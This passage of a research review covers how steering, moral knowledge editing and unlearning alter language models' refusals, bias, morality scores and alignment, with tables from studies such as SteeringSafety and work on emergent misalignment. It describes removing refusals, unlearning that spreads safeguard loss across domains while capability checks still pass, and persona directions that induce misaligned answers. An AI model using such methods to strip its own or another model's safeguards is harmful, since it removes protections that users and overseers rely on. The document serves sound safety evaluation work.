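Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent without reducing accuracy on BBQ. But Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, concluded that steering with such features was only marginally useful for reducing bias in realistic clinical tasks.

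### SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across 18 datasets. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the aim of reducing hallucination, reducing bias or removing refusals of harmful requests. Removing refusals is a way to test how easily someone could disable a model's safeguards. The researchers then measured what else had changed:

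side effect = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling. The table shows the typical change in percentage points, calculated in this way.

| Steering target | Social behaviours | Commonsense morality | Bias | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 12.9 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Reducing hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Reducing bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | – | 0.8 |

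The social behaviours are sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user engaged. In the morality test, the model judges short ethical dilemmas. Scores on both changed far more than reasoning scores did. In the worst cases, a social-behaviour score fell by 76 points and the morality score by 26.

The size and direction of these changes depended heavily on the model. Removing refusals severely reduced Llama's morality score but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right; the largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. A result from one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will change, even in direction.

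Improving a model's score on a test of morality can make its other behaviour worse. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better answers on the morality test, its score rose by up to 21.2 points, but with two of the steering methods it also became more biased and made up more facts when answering general knowledge questions.

The social-behaviour results are less certain than the others. Each of these tests has only about 110 prompts, so a 10-point change is about 11 answers. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in an earlier study its average agreement with people on these traits was moderate (a kappa of 0.71). The models also had to answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens, and might have added qualifications in a longer answer.

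### Moral edits that leave general ability intact

Huang and colleagues used knowledge editing to change moral behaviour deliberately. They edited a model's action or judgement in one scenario, towards either good or harmful behaviour, and then tested the model on other scenarios. Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to moral dilemmas. A single edit could shift moral accuracy across many scenarios, and changing the weights generally had a larger effect than giving the model new information in the prompt. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most easily, while judgements about duties were more stable.

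General ability hardly changed. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B before and after editing with ROME, averaged over five edits.

| Test | Before | After harmful edits | After benevolent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| General knowledge (NaturalQuestions) | 33.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Drawing inferences from text (NLI) | 85.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

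The mathematics score is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so the questions or the scoring may have been too easy to reveal a small loss. But the other three tests give the same result, and none of the four measures moral judgement.

This study shows that a narrow moral edit can spread, but not that an ordinary factual edit will do the same.

The researchers also asked some questions in two formats. In one, the model chooses whether a student discussing a group project should share the credit or exaggerate their own contribution. In the other, they ask only the open question, "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" Comparing the answers shows whether an edit changes what a model proposes on its own or only which option it picks.

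### Behaviours that unlearning can bring out

Unlearning can also change a model's judgements, depending on where it pushes the activations for the unwanted material. Dang and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous knowledge by pushing these activations along the direction of a chosen concept or, for comparison, along a random direction.

| Concept and model | Measure | Before | Random direction | Concept direction |
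|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Mistral 7B | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| Positive sentiment, Zephyr 7B | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% |
| Refusal, Llama 3 8B | Harmless instructions refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |

In the refusal experiment, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.8 to 62.5 percent. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miscount individual answers but is unlikely to explain such a large difference in refusals.

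The researchers chose these directions to produce the behaviours, so the results don't show how often unlearning causes them by accident. The random direction had little effect in the three examples above, but in another experiment it severely damaged Mistral's ability to follow the task. When asked to label positive reviews, the model gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" 93.2 percent of the time. A researcher who counted only correct labels might have concluded that the model had become more negative.

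### When unlearning spreads to other safety domains

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, made two models unlearn refusals in one domain and measured how often they refused requests in seven domains. "Emergent misalignment" is broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training. When the target was cybersecurity, the effect on other domains was fairly limited. Mistral 7B's refusal rate in the general safety domain fell from 94 to 64 percent, but its rates in the other five domains changed by less than 7 percentage points.

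When the target was general safety, the effect spread much further. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, before and after unlearning, and after unlearning with retained data from the affected domains.

| Domain | Mistral: before | After | With retained data | Qwen: before | After | With retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
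| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that retained data can largely restore the lost refusals. That is true for Mistral in cybersecurity, but Qwen regained only about half of its loss in that domain. In the bias domain, Mistral regained 30 percent of its loss and Qwen 21 percent. These are the best results from three data mixtures, so a developer who tried only one might see less recovery.

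MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen after the unlearning without retained data. The drops were small partly because the researchers kept only versions whose score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3 percent. The refusal results show that a model can pass such a check even after losing most of its safeguards in a domain nobody meant to change.

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has adopted harmful values. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 51.5 to 10.5 percent, so it may have become less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Asking the model for its own advice could help distinguish between these explanations. A model that has only lost its habit of refusing should still recommend honest and safe actions over dishonest or harmful ones when both are easy to describe.

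### Four explanations for an apparent change in values

A lower score on a moral test could result from a real change in values, a change of persona (the character the model writes as), general damage to the model, or an artefact of the prompts. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Change in values | The shift has the same direction in forced choices, advice and open-ended writing, and persists when the wording and the assigned role change |
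| Change of persona | Tone and self-description change along with the verdicts, and assigning both models the same role removes most of the difference |
| General damage | Invalid or incoherent answers become more common, and an unrelated edit of similar strength causes the same shift |
| Artefact of the prompts | The shift disappears when the researcher reverses the statements, swaps the options or changes the scoring |

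Checking for artefacts first makes sense because it takes the least work. For example, an edited model's agreement with "Tenants should report repaired leaks" might rise from 80 to 90 percent. If its agreement with "Tenants need not report repaired leaks" also rises, from 20 to 30 percent, the model has become more agreeable in general and has not changed its view on reporting leaks.

Siu and colleagues found a scoring artefact in their test of political views. They had planned to read each model's chosen option from its text, but 35 percent of the steered Gemma model's answers and 67 percent of Llama's were not valid options. They compared the probabilities of the options instead and got very different results. The probabilities are better evidence of which view a model favours, while the invalid answers are a side effect that users would notice.

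The choice of questions can also change the apparent size of an effect. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

To rule out general damage, the same paper counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. A vector for the opposite view is another useful control in steering experiments. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) ran this kind of test and found that vectors for rival moral theories could replace one another. A shift caused by one such vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted the corresponding theory.

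The best evidence for a change of persona comes from fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for directions in Qwen2.5-14B that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. The model processed identical responses after a description of each speaker, so the wording of the responses could not explain the difference. Fine-tuning on harmful material made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Blocking the persona directions during training reduced the rate to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

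Tone alone is unlikely to explain this result, since about 82 percent of the shared persona structure lay outside the directions for style. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method did not isolate the side effect. The experiment covers one model and did not involve unlearning. It could be repeated on the models that had unlearned refusals. If blocking the persona directions restored refusals in the bias domain but left those in the target domain low, a change of persona would be the more likely explanation for the loss of refusals outside the target domain.
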